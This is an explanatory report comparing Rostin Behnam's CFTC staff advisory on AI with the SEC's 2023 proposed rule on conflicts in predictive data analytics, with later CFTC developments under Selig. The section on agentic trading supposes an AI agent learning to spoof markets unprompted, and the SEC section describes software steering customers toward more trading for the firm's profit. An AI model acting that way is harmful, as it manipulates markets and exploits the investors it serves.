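# Rostin Behnam's approach to AI regulation compared with that of his SEC and CFTC colleagues

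## The two agencies and the kinds of regulation open to them

Rostin Behnam was chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets, until January 2025. As artificial intelligence (AI) spread through those markets, his agency requested public comment and then, in December 2024, issued a staff advisory that applied existing rules to AI. It proposed no rule specific to AI. Colleagues at the CFTC and at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the other main US market regulator, took other routes. In July 2023 the SEC, under its chair Gary Gensler, had proposed a binding rule on conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. In May 2024 the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts sponsored by Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero, published recommendations on AI.

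Behnam spent six and a half years as a Senate counsel before President Trump appointed him to the CFTC, he recalled at his farewell event (Brookings, *Commodity Derivatives Regulation*, 2025). He took office as a commissioner on 6 September 2017 (CFTC, 2017). His fellow commissioners elected him acting chairman from 21 January 2021. President Biden nominated him as full chairman, the Senate confirmed him unanimously, and he was sworn in on 4 January 2022, according to his official CFTC biography, *Chairman Rostin Behnam*. On 7 January 2025, he announced that he would give up the chairmanship on 20 January and leave the agency on 7 February (*Chairman Rostin Behnam Announces Departure from CFTC*, 2025). He gave his last official remarks on 8 January.

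### What each agency oversees

The CFTC oversees futures, options and swaps. A futures contract fixes a price now for a trade at a later date. In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments, such as interest at a fixed rate for interest at a floating one. The SEC oversees stocks and bonds, along with the brokers who sell them and the advisers who manage money for clients. Aaron Klein, who moderated the Brookings event, said that no other major power divides its capital markets between two regulators, and he traced the split to the place of farming in American society. The CFTC's predecessor was an office of the Department of Agriculture.

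The two agencies also oversee markets with different participants. The market for 10-year Treasury futures is one of the largest the CFTC oversees. About 2,500 traders exchange more than 1.7 million contracts there on an average day, according to *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the 2023 U.S. Treasury Market Conference* (Behnam, November 2023). In the 2-year contract, the top 50 holders had about 60% of the open positions. These holders are banks, hedge funds and asset managers. The brokers and advisers that the SEC regulates serve households, which hold shares and funds in brokerage and retirement accounts.

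That difference bears on how each agency writes its rules. In *Rules for Principles and Principles for Rules*, Tarbert (2020), Behnam's predecessor as CFTC chairman, argued that retail investors generally cannot negotiate terms with the firms that serve them and may lack the means to monitor those firms, so detailed rules may protect them better. He also described the CFTC as generally more principles-based than the SEC. But the contrast in clientele has weakened. Behnam's last speech described a significant expansion of both retail and institutional participation in CFTC markets.

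Congress designed each agency to have five commissioners, with no more than three from one party. Michael Selig has been the CFTC's only commissioner for nearly a year, and two nominees await a vote of the full Senate, according to Marquez (2026) in *CFTC nominations advance to full Senate following committee approval*. The SEC has two commissioners and two nominees also awaiting a full Senate vote, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026). Most of the decisions discussed below require a commission vote, so for now Selig makes them alone at the CFTC.

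### Principles-based, prescriptive, technology-neutral

Principles-based regulation sets the outcome a firm must achieve and leaves the method largely to the firm. Prescriptive regulation, which Behnam and Tarbert both call "rules-based", sets the steps a firm must take. In a common example that Tarbert uses, "Do not drive faster than 55 mph" is a rule and "Drive prudently" is a principle. A driver under the rule always knows whether he is complying, but 55 is too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty highway. Under the principle, both the driver and the police officer who stops him have to use judgment. *Rules v. Principles as Approaches to Financial Market Regulation* (2009), an article in a Harvard law journal, says detailed rules are attractive because they let firms "tick-the-box" and be sure of having complied.

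Almost no regime relies only on principles or only on rules, and Tarbert treats the choice as a question of how much of each to use. He favors principles where technology changes quickly, because detailed rules soon go out of date, and where firms can achieve the same goal in several ways. He favors rules where there is only one way to comply, or where the aim is to ban something plainly bad, such as fraud.

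Behnam has long rejected the idea that regulating by principles means leniency. In *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the FIA Boca 2024*, a speech to the futures industry, Behnam (2024) said there is "nothing light touch" about principles. He repeated a point he had made since 2018, that principles fail without clear guidance from the regulator, adequate means of measuring compliance, and a willingness to punish firms that do not comply.

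He had applied a similar test to his own agency. In June 2020 the commission proposed three "Risk Principles" on electronic trading, three sentences in all, one of which would have exchanges adopt rules to prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020), Behnam objected that the proposal left its key terms undefined. The commission assured exchanges that their current practice was probably good enough but reserved the power to decide otherwise later, which he called a "blank check". A firm cannot plan under those conditions, and it never gets to comment on the standard that the agency will eventually apply to it. Good principles-based regulation, he wrote, "should look a lot like rules-based regulation". When the commission adopted the principles that December with a single word changed,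 he dissented again in a second statement under the same title (2020), arguing that they merely codified what exchanges already did.

Technology-neutral regulation applies the same duty whatever tool a firm uses, and it can be either prescriptive or principles-based. For example, federal law requires a futures exchange to keep records of its business for at least five years. That duty is prescriptive because it sets a minimum period instead of leaving it to judgment, and it is technology-neutral because it covers both paper ledgers and cloud servers. The 2020 Risk Principles were less prescriptive about method, but they were not technology-neutral, since they applied only to electronic trading. So when Behnam (2025), in *Keynote Address of Chairman Rostin Behnam*, described the CFTC's approach to AI as "technology-neutral", firms could not tell from that description alone how much detail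 to expect.

### Core principles

The CFTC's preference for principles has a basis in statute. In 2000 Congress added "core principles" to the Commodity Exchange Act, which the agency administers. These are broad duties that exchanges and clearinghouses must meet, and an exchange has 23 of them. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, revised the principles and extended the model to swap execution facilities, the trading platforms for swaps.

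The fourth, on preventing market disruption, is typical. Under the U.S. Code's *Designation of boards of trade as contract markets*, an exchange must have the "capacity and responsibility" to prevent manipulation, price distortion and disruptions of delivery or cash settlement. Its surveillance and enforcement practices must include real-time monitoring of trading and accurate reconstruction of trades. The statute does not specify how to do this, so an exchange could put more analysts on a surveillance desk, buy commercial software or train a machine-learning model on its order book. Whichever it chooses, the exchange is answerable for manipulation that the method should have caught but missed.

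A further clause gives exchanges "reasonable discretion" over how they comply with the core principles "unless otherwise determined by the Commission by rule or regulation". A majority of CFTC commissioners can therefore narrow that discretion by rule without going back to Congress. The CFTC can also write a regulation that leaves most of the discretion in place. For example, Regulation 38.255, as quoted in the Federal Register (2020), obliges exchanges to "establish and maintain risk control mechanisms" against price distortions and market disruptions. This rule is binding even though it is worded like a principle, so the style of a text doesn't show its legal force.

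### What binds a firm, and what a successor can undo

Legal force depends on who approved a document and by what procedure. The table ranks four instruments from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Who must approve it | Effect on a firm | How a successor undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | A majority of commissioners, after notice-and-comment rulemaking: a published proposal, public comments and a final vote | The firm must comply, and the agency can bring a case if it does not | By a new rulemaking, with its own proposal, comments and final vote |
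| Commission guidance | A majority of commissioners; public comment is usually optional | Gives the commission's reading of duties that already exist | By a vote of the commission |
| Staff advisory | Senior agency staff, with no vote of the commission | Gives the staff's view of existing duties, which the commissioners need not share | By a staff notice of withdrawal |
| Advisory committee report | The committee's outside members | None | Nothing to undo; the agency can ignore it |

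Behnam's farewell speech mentions an example of each kind. Under his chairmanship, the commission adopted a final rule on clearing certain interest-rate swaps. In September 2024 it issued guidance for exchanges that list derivatives on carbon credits, after taking comments on a draft. Commission staff issued the AI advisory in December 2024. In 2020, a subcommittee of an advisory committee he sponsored published a nonbinding report on climate risk with 53 recommendations.

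In the same speech, he acknowledged the weakness of less formal measures, saying that part of his agenda as chairman was to deal with stopgaps that "fell short of providing the binding assurance of Commission action". Tarbert similarly describes no-action letters, in which staff tell a firm that they will not recommend enforcement over specified conduct, as "by nature impermanent". A staff document can still influence firms, because they expect to meet the same staff in examinations, but relying on one is risky because those staff may leave.

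The table omits proposed rules because they have no force until the final vote. The CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, in December 2015, after a series of accidents with trading software, and revised the proposal a year later. It would have required risk controls on orders before they reached the market. People often disagree about whether a rule is prescriptive or principles-based, as they did over Regulation AT. The Federal Register's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records that commenters called the proposal overly prescriptive. But Behnam pointed out that the commission had described it as principles-based, and some commenters had found it too principles-based.

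The CFTC had proposed Regulation AT unanimously. In June 2020 later commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it and four to one to propose the Risk Principles in its place, according to Mondaq's *CFTC considers new approach to regulation of electronic trading*. Behnam thought it was a "dangerous precedent" to hold a formal vote to withdraw a previous commission's unanimous proposal. If Regulation AT had been a final rule, the new majority would have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it, with a public record open to challenge in court.

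### Where principles fell short: the swap data rules

Behnam's best example of principles-based regulation failing concerns swap reporting and comes from his November 2023 speech at the Treasury Market Conference. Before 2008, nobody outside the dealing banks had a full view of the swaps market. The Dodd-Frank Act required firms to report each swap to a data repository, where regulators could see it, and required public release of an anonymous version in real time.

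For its first reporting rules, the CFTC took the "largely principles-based" approach it used for futures. Firms reported, but they had no common data standard and did not agree on how to report. Many large dealers profited from the market's opacity, and no firm, large or small, was eager to be first. Behnam said the lack of shared standards became clear once the data began to arrive, and the agency had to turn to a "more rules-based approach".

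Suppose one bank reports a swap with "Acme Holdings" and another reports a swap with "ACME HLDGS LTD". Both reports are truthful, but a regulator's computer cannot add up what Acme owes, because nothing in the data shows that the two names belong to one company. To fix this, regulators worked internationally for about a decade on a set of standard codes. In 2011 the G20 called for a legal entity identifier, a single code for each party to a trade. From 2014 a joint group of central-bank and securities regulators drew up codes for individual transactions and products, along with definitions, formats and permitted values for other fields. The CFTC wrote many of these into its rules in 2020, and the new rules took effect in December 2022.

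This case differs from market surveillance in two ways. First, a reporting format is useful only if every firm uses it, whereas one exchange's choice of monitoring software does not make another's less effective. Tarbert's test, that rules work better where there is only one way to comply, does not quite capture this, because each firm could comply in many ways and the problem was that firms chose different ones. Second, leaving the method to firms works best when they want the result, or at least do not mind it, and some swap dealers had good commercial reasons to prefer unclear data.

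The episode is weaker evidence that the CFTC should have written detailed rules from the start. In 2010 the agency could not have ordered firms to use the legal entity identifier, which did not yet exist. The detailed rules took effect twelve years after the statute.

Behnam was speaking of data standards, not drawing a lesson for AI. He discussed AI later in the speech, mainly to describe the CFTC's own use of it, for instance to find errors in the data that exchanges send it. He also promised a staff task force and a request for comment on AI in the markets, but left open whether guidance or rules would follow. A year later, at the annual meeting of the securities industry's trade group, he said that he saw value in principles for regulating technology and that prescriptive rules tended to be too inflexible, according to Global Relay's *SIFMA Annual 2024* (2024).

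## How Behnam's CFTC applied existing rules to AI

The task force that Behnam had promised in November 2023 issued its request for comment on 25 January 2024. Behnam had said in advance that staff would ask firms how they used or might use AI in areas such as trading, risk management and cybersecurity, with particular attention to safety, bias and customer protection. Explaining his pace to derivatives lawyers the day after the request came out, Behnam (2024) said in *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the ABA Business Law Section* that rules made in haste to earn "an immediate victory lap" seldom help a market, and neither does waiting for perfect conditions. The request stayed open for 90 days and drew 26 responses.

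On 1 May 2024 Behnam named Ted Kaouk the CFTC's first Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. The job concerned the agency's own tools more than the industry's. Kaouk was to carry out a strategy for using data and AI across the CFTC, where enforcement staff already used algorithms to find spoofing (misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel). But he was also director of the Division of Data, and in that role he and three other division directors signed the staff advisory on AI, letter 24-17, on 5 December 2024.

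In *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, issued that day, Behnam (2024) called the advisory "a measured first step" and an example of the CFTC's "technology-neutral approach". He described the CFTC's regulation in general as principles-based, but he did not apply that label to the advisory, which it fits only in part. The duties that CFTC (2024) staff listed in the advisory are all technology-neutral, and they range from broad core principles to detailed regulations on margin, account statements and customer money.

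Staff took their definition of AI from President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set, which is broad enough to include a simple statistical forecast. This breadth caused no problems because no duty in the letter depends on whether a system counts as AI. For the same reason, little changed for firms when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

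### Exchanges, clearinghouses and intermediaries

Staff sorted the duties by type of firm and, for exchanges, started with order processing. An exchange might use AI to predict trades and reserve computing capacity for them, to cut the delay in sending messages after the trades. Staff said that Core Principle 9 still applies, which requires the exchange to run a competitive, open and efficient market that protects price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what a contract is worth. They did not explain how such a system might breach the principle. One possibility is that a trader could get hold of its forecasts of incoming orders and profit from them.

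Market surveillance is the more familiar use of AI. A model can flag wash trading, in which someone trades with himself to fake activity, or front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's order. Staff reminded exchanges and swap execution facilities that the core principles still require enough compliance staff and resources for this work, but did not specify a number.

The duties on system safeguards are more concrete. Whether an exchange builds its AI or buys it, CFTC staff expect it to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, with controls in seven areas that include information security, disaster recovery and quality assurance. Swap data repositories have the same duties. These firms must also give staff advance notice of material planned changes to automated systems that may affect reliability, security or capacity. The notice rule is easy to apply when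 an exchange replaces its matching software every few years. If a supplier retrains a model every month, the exchange has to decide each time whether the change is material, and the letter gives no guidance on how to decide.

A clearinghouse stands between the buyer and seller of a trade and fulfills the trade if one of them defaults. Staff expected clearinghouses to use AI to detect cyber intrusions, update old computer code, assess their members and find failed trades before settlement. The letter is firm on outsourcing because regulation 39.18(d)(2) already makes a clearinghouse responsible for work it hands to someone else. If a vendor's model misses a failed trade, the clearinghouse is accountable to the CFTC, even if it has a claim against the vendor.

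Other risks match existing duties less closely, and an agency that works only from existing duties can address a new risk only where one of them covers it. Staff observed that a clearinghouse's chatbot might have access to data about its members, then cited core principles on admitting members and monitoring credit exposure to them. Neither principle, as staff summarized them, concerns confidentiality. The word "bias" does not appear in the letter, though Behnam had named it in 2023 as a concern for the request for comment.

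The last group consists of intermediaries: brokers, swap dealers, fund operators and trading advisers. A fund operator that uses generative AI to update a disclosure document or prepare account statements must meet the same requirements as when employees wrote them. A broker that uses AI to account for customer money must still keep that money separate from its own.

### A swap dealer's margin system

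When two parties trade a swap without a clearinghouse, each is exposed to the other's default. Section 23.152 of the CFTC's regulations requires swap dealers to collect initial margin from certain counterparties. This is collateral, taken at the start, to cover what the dealer could lose while replacing the swap if the counterparty failed. In the letter, staff wrote that a dealer that uses AI to help with this must still "confirm the adequate performance of such a system" so that it manages the risk properly.

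Suppose a dealer's AI system reads its contracts, calculates how much collateral each counterparty owes and sends the demands. It misreads an amended contract and asks a hedge fund for $8 million instead of $12 million. Under the existing rule, the dealer is clearly as responsible for the $4 million shortfall as it would be if a clerk had mistyped the number. If the fund then defaults, the dealer also bears any loss caused by the missing collateral.

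It is less clear what the dealer should have done beforehand. It could have run the new system alongside the old one for three months, had an employee check a sample of demands every day, or recalculated all of them with separate software. Staff did not choose among these or give an acceptable error rate. The AI system that reads the contracts and sends the demands has to be "adequate", whereas a neighboring regulation, section 23.154, sets a numerical standard for models that calculate initial margin. Those models must generally cover potential losses with 99% confidence over ten business days.

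CFTC staff wrote that their AI advisory letter was not a compliance checklist and that its list of duties was "neither exhaustive nor definitive". The letter imposes no duty specific to AI and, as a staff advisory, is not binding. Staff also wrote that changes in the technology could lead them to revise the letter, issue more guidance or recommend that the commission propose new regulations. Behnam left the chairmanship less than seven weeks after the letter, so any further action was left to his successors.

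### The operational resilience proposal

Behnam's CFTC also proposed new rules to address technology risks. In early 2023, a cyber incident struck ION Cleared Derivatives, whose software many futures brokers used to process trades. Brokers could not report positions accurately or on time, and the CFTC had to delay its weekly public report on who holds what in futures markets. In December 2023, the month before its request for comment on AI, the commission voted unanimously to propose a binding rule on operational resilience.

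The proposed rule would have required futures brokers, swap dealers and major swap participants to set up and maintain a framework with three parts: an information security program, a program for managing outside suppliers, and a plan for operating through a disaster. The commission also proposed nonbinding guidance on suppliers. Behnam said the design was consistent with "our principles-based approach", since each firm would fit its framework to its size, complexity and risks.

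The rule would have applied to AI, though AI was not its target. A broker that rents a model from an outside company would have had to assess and monitor that supplier and plan for outages. The supplier would have had no direct obligations to the CFTC, but the rule would have affected it through its contracts with brokers. By comparison, the advisory reminds intermediaries that they remain responsible when a third party runs their technology, but it does not describe a program for managing that third party.

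Behnam promised to get the proposal "across the finish line in 2024", but the year ended without a final vote, and brokers and dealers had no new duty when he left the agency. The episode suggests that he was willing to write rules once he could point to a failure and the weakness behind it, and he did not yet have an AI equivalent of the ION incident.

### Too little, or too much

In response to the request for comment, public-interest groups asked for binding duties, while trade associations opposed any AI-specific rules or definitions. Staff wrote that the comments had informed the advisory but did not say which arguments they accepted. The commission would have had to respond to significant comments if it had issued a final rule, but the agency chose a staff letter, which did not require a response.

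In 2020 Behnam objected to the Risk Principles on electronic trading because their undefined terms let the agency decide afterwards what counted as compliance. The advisory's term "adequate performance" is open to the same complaint, which is an argument for something firmer. In the advisory's defense, it adds no new duties, whereas the Risk Principles did, and a dealer can look up how much margin it owes and when. This defense works well for margin but less well for the instruction to follow best practices for AI systems, because those practices were far from settled in 2024.

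Another weakness is that almost every duty in the letter concerns the conduct of a single firm. Suppose ten funds use similar trading models and all sell on the same signal. The price could collapse even if each fund had tested its model carefully and kept perfect records. The CFTC's existing rules partly address this by requiring exchanges to maintain risk controls against price distortions, whatever the cause. But an exchange can halt trading only on its own market, and it may not know that the models are alike until the funds have all sold.

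The opposite complaint is that staff asked for too much. Staff wrote that they expect firms to assess the risks of using AI and to update policies, procedures, controls and systems "as appropriate", and that examiners may raise the subject. A compliance officer who reads that will probably commission an AI risk assessment, although no commissioner voted to require one. Staff would reply that, as they note in the letter, firms should review any material system change for compliance, so AI gets no special treatment. That seems right for a new matching engine but is less persuasive for an office chatbot, and a firm cannot be sure which of its tools an examiner will ask about.

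Industry representatives made more recent arguments at the first meeting of the CFTC's Innovation Advisory Committee, on 20 August 2026. They came from crypto, traditional finance and technology, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026), so the meeting represents one side of the dispute. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, argued that the most advanced models help defenders more than attackers, because a company can scan its own private code for flaws before releasing it, John Lothian News reported. Participants nevertheless accepted that safeguards need updating for systems that trade with little human involvement. One proposal was to replace manual audits with formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Such a proof would give "adequate performance" a definite meaning for conventional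 software, but it would be much harder to produce for a trading model that learns from data, because nobody has written down exactly what the model should do.

### Selig and the possibility of AI rules

If staff withdrew letter 24-17, firms would still owe every duty listed in it, because those duties come from the statute and the regulations. New rules would therefore matter far more than whether staff kept the letter.

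Michael Selig, the current chairman, has described his general approach in much the same words as Behnam. In a March 2026 speech to the futures industry, he emphasized principles-based regulation (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency’s Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda*). The same month, the CFTC set up an Innovation Task Force whose remit includes AI and autonomous systems. But Selig has gone further than Behnam did on AI. On 12 May, he said the agency may introduce regulations on the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated entities (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*).

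Selig's reason has to do with companies' plans to put AI models into trading-advice software and into exchanges themselves. He said the CFTC was already meeting with such companies, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. He expected many new products that let people develop trading strategies and ask for financial advice through a chat window. He did not want to stifle innovation but thought that algorithms for trading or advice would need guardrails. A rule limited to such higher-risk uses could still be principles-based, but if it applied only to AI it would not be technology-neutral. It would also need a definition of AI with legal force, which the advisory did not need.

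### Who answers for an agent's trades

In September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables called the Frontier Forum. It devoted the first, on 28 October 2026, to AI and "agentic finance", meaning software agents that transact on someone's behalf. The first of two sessions on the agenda covered how advanced systems affect trading, price formation and risk management. The second covered whether and how the CFTC's framework applies when autonomous agents trade for market participants, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The agenda contained no proposed rule.

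In his speech "Remarks at Frontier Forum on Super Intelligence", carried by Targeted News Service, Selig imagined a refrigerator that stakes Ether, a cryptocurrency, and puts the proceeds toward groceries. Staking means locking up coins to help run a network in return for a reward. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), he asked whether the developer of such an agent would have to register, who would be responsible for its actions, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. He said the current framework assumes that regulators can identify each participant and its financial role. He also warned that agents built on similar models might trade in correlated ways, as in the case of the ten funds.

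Existing rules settle the simplest case, in which a swap dealer runs an AI agent. The dealer must comply with the CFTC's rules as it would when using any other technology, including technology it rents. The Commodity Exchange Act also makes a company responsible for what an agent "or other person" does for it within the scope of employment. Congress had people in mind, and a court would have to decide whether software fits those words, but a regulated firm would be unlikely to escape responsibility by arguing that its own program acted alone.

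Offenses that depend on a state of mind are harder to prove when an AI agent does the trading. The Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade goes through. A human spoofer often leaves evidence of intent in messages to colleagues or instructions to a programmer. An agent that learns by trial and error could learn to place and cancel large orders because doing so makes money, without anyone telling it to or its owner noticing. The CFTC could still pursue a registered firm for failing to supervise its trading, but to prove spoofing it would need to show that a person had the intent or persuade a court to infer it from the agent's conduct.

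Neither the refrigerator's owner nor its manufacturer is registered with the CFTC, so Letter 24-17, which covers only CFTC-regulated entities, does not apply to them. If the appliance traded futures, the account would belong to the owner, who would bear the losses, and the broker would know the owner's name. The manufacturer's position is uncertain, because a business that advises others on derivatives trading for pay may have to register as a commodity trading advisor, but an agent that trades without recommending anything does not fit that category neatly. The example also involves crypto, and the CFTC has no general power to regulate cash markets in digital assets. A bill to create a federal framework for them was still pending in Congress in August.

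Selig did not resolve these questions at the forum. He promised a "grounded" approach that took account of the risks and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. For agents that regulated firms run themselves, he could probably rely on the duties that Behnam's staff listed. If he wants developers to be responsible for agents they sell to the public, the CFTC will have to interpret its registration categories broadly or write a new rule.

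## Gensler's proposed rule on conflicts of interest in predictive technology

Behnam's staff explained how firms' existing duties apply to AI, while Gensler's SEC proposed a new duty. It was aimed at one kind of harm, in which a firm uses software to learn what influences each investor and then uses that knowledge partly for its own profit.

In the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, Gensler illustrated the harm with his own response to colors. His mother used to dress his twin brother in red and him in green, so often that he might now react less well to green prompts. A brokerage app could learn this from his behavior and show him another color. That would be harmless, even helpful, if the new color led him to better decisions. But the app might pick whichever color made him trade more, and he couldn't tell which it had done.

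A salesman can exploit only one customer at a time, but the SEC argued in its 2023 proposing release, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, that software can spread the same bias across all of a firm's customers at once through its chatbot, phone notifications and automated advice. The firm may not know about the bias. For example, a model that compares funds using current fees for the firm's own funds and older, higher fees for its rivals' funds will favor the firm's funds, even if nobody designed it to.

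The SEC cited a 2022 settlement with Charles Schwab as an example of actual harm. The agency alleged that Schwab had preset the share of cash in its "no fee" automated portfolios to guarantee revenue for an affiliate, without telling clients. The case is weak support for a new rule, since the SEC brought it under existing law and the allegations concerned a preset cash level, not a model that had learned from customers.

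The proposal also drew on more than 2,300 responses to a request for comment in 2021, the year of the trading frenzy in GameStop shares. Pace University's investor clinic wrote that price alerts lead people to check their portfolios and make trades they would not otherwise have made. A professional game designer reported being drawn into day trading by investment apps and said some friends now talked "more like gamblers than actual investors". These accounts make the harm plausible but do not show how large it is.

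### Five questions for a firm

On 26 July 2023 the commission voted 3–2 to issue the proposal, as Powell (2023) reported in *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented. The rule would have covered all brokers and all advisers registered with the SEC and required each firm to work through five questions.

The first test is whether a tool is a "covered technology", which the SEC defined as any analytical, technological or computational method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The definition does not mention AI. It covers a spreadsheet that uses past correlations to recommend a mix of assets, and off-the-shelf language software that drafts advertisements. It excludes a web page that only displays a customer's balance and past returns, and a chatbot that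 resets passwords.

Next, the firm would have asked whether it used the tool in an "investor interaction". The term covered almost any contact, including emails, notifications, advertisements and trades that an adviser made in a client's account. A broker who read a program's suggestion and passed it on in conversation would also have been using the tool in an interaction. For brokers, the rule would have protected only people investing for personal or household purposes, but for advisers it would have protected every client and every investor in the funds they ran. The rule would not have covered back-office work such as routing orders.

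The third question is whether the use involves a conflict of interest. It does whenever the technology takes into account the interest of the firm or of an individual who works there, even if that interest gets little weight and is one factor among thousands. The SEC defended this breadth by arguing that a firm cannot know which factors matter until it checks. Firms would have had to test each tool before first using it, before any material change, and periodically after that. Extending a tool to a new class of assets would have required a new test, but a security patch would not.

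For many conflicts, the analysis would have ended at the fourth question, which is whether the conflict puts the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. An adviser's model might show the adviser's performance fee next to the client's expected return. This is a conflict, but it is harmless if the client does as well as they would if the model ignored the fee. If the model screens out good investments because the adviser's fee would be too small, the adviser has put its own interest first.

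In that case the firm must promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect. To eliminate it, the firm ends the practice behind it or removes its own interest from what the software considers. To neutralize it, the firm lets the software consider that interest but keeps it from biasing the result, for instance by giving more weight to the investor's costs. The SEC made an exception for conflicts that exist only because a firm wants people to open an account. It did not exempt firms that steer people into options trading or borrowing to invest because those are more profitable for the firm.

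### A trading app

Suppose a broker charges no commission and is paid by the trading firm that executes its customers' orders. Its app chooses prompts by a score equal to a prompt's predicted value to the customer plus half its predicted effect on trading. The app is choosing between two prompts for a customer who is saving for retirement.

| Prompt | Value to customer | Effect on trading | Score |
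|---|---|---|---|
| "Most of your savings are in one stock" | 8 | 1 | 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 |
| "This stock is up 9% today" | 3 | 12 | 3 + 6 = 9 |

The app sends the second prompt. Its scoring model is a covered technology because it predicts and guides trading. The prompt is an investor interaction, even though news that a stock has risen is not normally a recommendation. The formula creates a conflict because it includes trading volume, which brings the broker revenue. To find out whether the conflict puts the broker's interest ahead of the customer's, the broker's engineers can run the formula with and without the trading term. Without it, the first prompt scores 8 and the second scores 3. The broker's interest changed which prompt was sent, to the customer's detriment, so the broker has to act.

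The simplest way to remove the conflict is to delete the trading term. The SEC wrote that substituting a proxy leaves the conflict in place, so replacing the term with minutes spent in the app would not help if those minutes are a proxy for trading.

Doubling the weight on customer value while keeping the trading term would not reliably neutralize the conflict. The first prompt would then score higher, 16.5 to 12. But if the next day's choice is between a prompt worth 5 to the customer with no effect on trading and one worth 4 with a trading effect of 10, the prompt that is worse for the customer scores higher, 13 to 10. To be safe, the broker would have to use trading volume only to break ties between prompts that are equally good for the customer, and it would then gain little by keeping the term.

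The example also works only if the broker can measure a prompt's value to the customer. The broker can count trades by the evening but may need years to learn whether the prompt helped the customer's retirement. The SEC set no numerical weights and left the comparison to the facts and circumstances of each case.

### Records and black boxes

Any firm that used covered technology with investors would have needed written policies, even if it had found no conflicts. The policies would have had to describe the material features of each tool and explain how the firm evaluates its tools, determines whether a conflict places its interests ahead of investors', and decides how to address the conflict. The firm would have had to review the policies at least once a year. A firm without them would have violated the rule even if no investor had lost money.

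The record-keeping duties were more detailed. A firm would have had to list every covered technology and the dates when it introduced or materially changed each one. It would also have had to record its test methods, its reasons for each decision about a conflict, and every time someone altered, overrode or disabled a tool. Brokers would have had to keep these records for six years and advisers for at least five.

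The SEC called the proposal "principles-based". That description fits the central duty, since firms could choose how to test for conflicts and how to remedy them, but the record-keeping duties were prescriptive.

The rule would have been hardest to meet for models whose workings nobody can fully explain. The SEC noted that a firm may not know exactly what is in the training data of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A firm that could not identify all the conflicts in such a model probably could not have used it with investors. The SEC suggested building in "explainability" features that show why a model reached a result, but it also asked commenters whether firms could do this. Running a model with and without a given factor avoids some of this difficulty because the firm doesn't need to understand the model's inner workings, but it helps only if the firm already suspects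 that factor and can remove it.

### Why disclosure would not have been enough

Disclosure is a common remedy for conflicts of interest in US securities law. An adviser has a fiduciary duty to serve its client's best interest, and it must either eliminate each conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires brokers to disclose every conflict associated with a recommendation to a retail customer. For some conflicts disclosure is not enough, and brokers must, for example, end sales contests for particular securities.

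The SEC argued that disclosure fails when software adapts to each customer. The trading app's owner would have to describe a formula that changes as the model learns, in a long, technical notice that would soon be out of date. Customers who understood the notice might still tap the button, because the prompt works on their psychology even when they are informed. Gensler also pointed out that existing rules already required a firm to act in the investor's best interest even after disclosing a conflict.

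The proposal went beyond existing duties by making disclosure alone insufficient to address a conflict and by covering prompts that are not recommendations. But it was narrower in one respect than an adviser's fiduciary duty, which extends to any interest that might sway its advice, even unconsciously. The new duty to eliminate or neutralize conflicts applied only where the firm's interest actually came ahead of investors' interests.

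In its press release, the SEC (2023) described the proposed rules as "building off existing legal standards", and Gensler said that firms would have to meet their obligations "regardless of the technology used". Behnam could have described the CFTC's advisory in the same terms, but the advisory created no duties, while the SEC's rules would have imposed a new requirement on firms.

### Peirce, Uyeda and the industry

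Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, denied that the proposal was technology-neutral and called the commission's attitude to technology "hostile". She argued that the rule would subject some tools to an onerous review that other methods escape. She was right that it treated methods differently. The rule would not cover a broker who used only his own judgment to choose the day's most profitable stock to push on customers by phone, though Regulation Best Interest would apply to his recommendations. If he took the idea from a spreadsheet model, the proposed rule would cover him. The SEC's justification was the scale at which software works, but Peirce replied that earlier technologies had also helped firms expand rapidly.

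She was more troubled by the rejection of disclosure, which she thought treated investors as "powerless pawns" even though the whole system assumes they can think for themselves. This overstates the rule's effect. Customers could still have bought whatever they liked, and the rule would have limited what a firm could tune its software to achieve.

In the SEC's *Statement on the Proposals re: Conflicts of Interest*, Uyeda called the definition of covered technology "breathtakingly broad" because it seemed to include a simple calculator and perhaps even an abacus. The SEC accepted that the definition included spreadsheets but said that firms could use simple methods to evaluate simple tools. A calculator does not factor in the firm's interest, so the analysis would have ended at the third question, but the firm would still have had to document that conclusion. Uyeda foresaw "countless hours"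 of such documentation.

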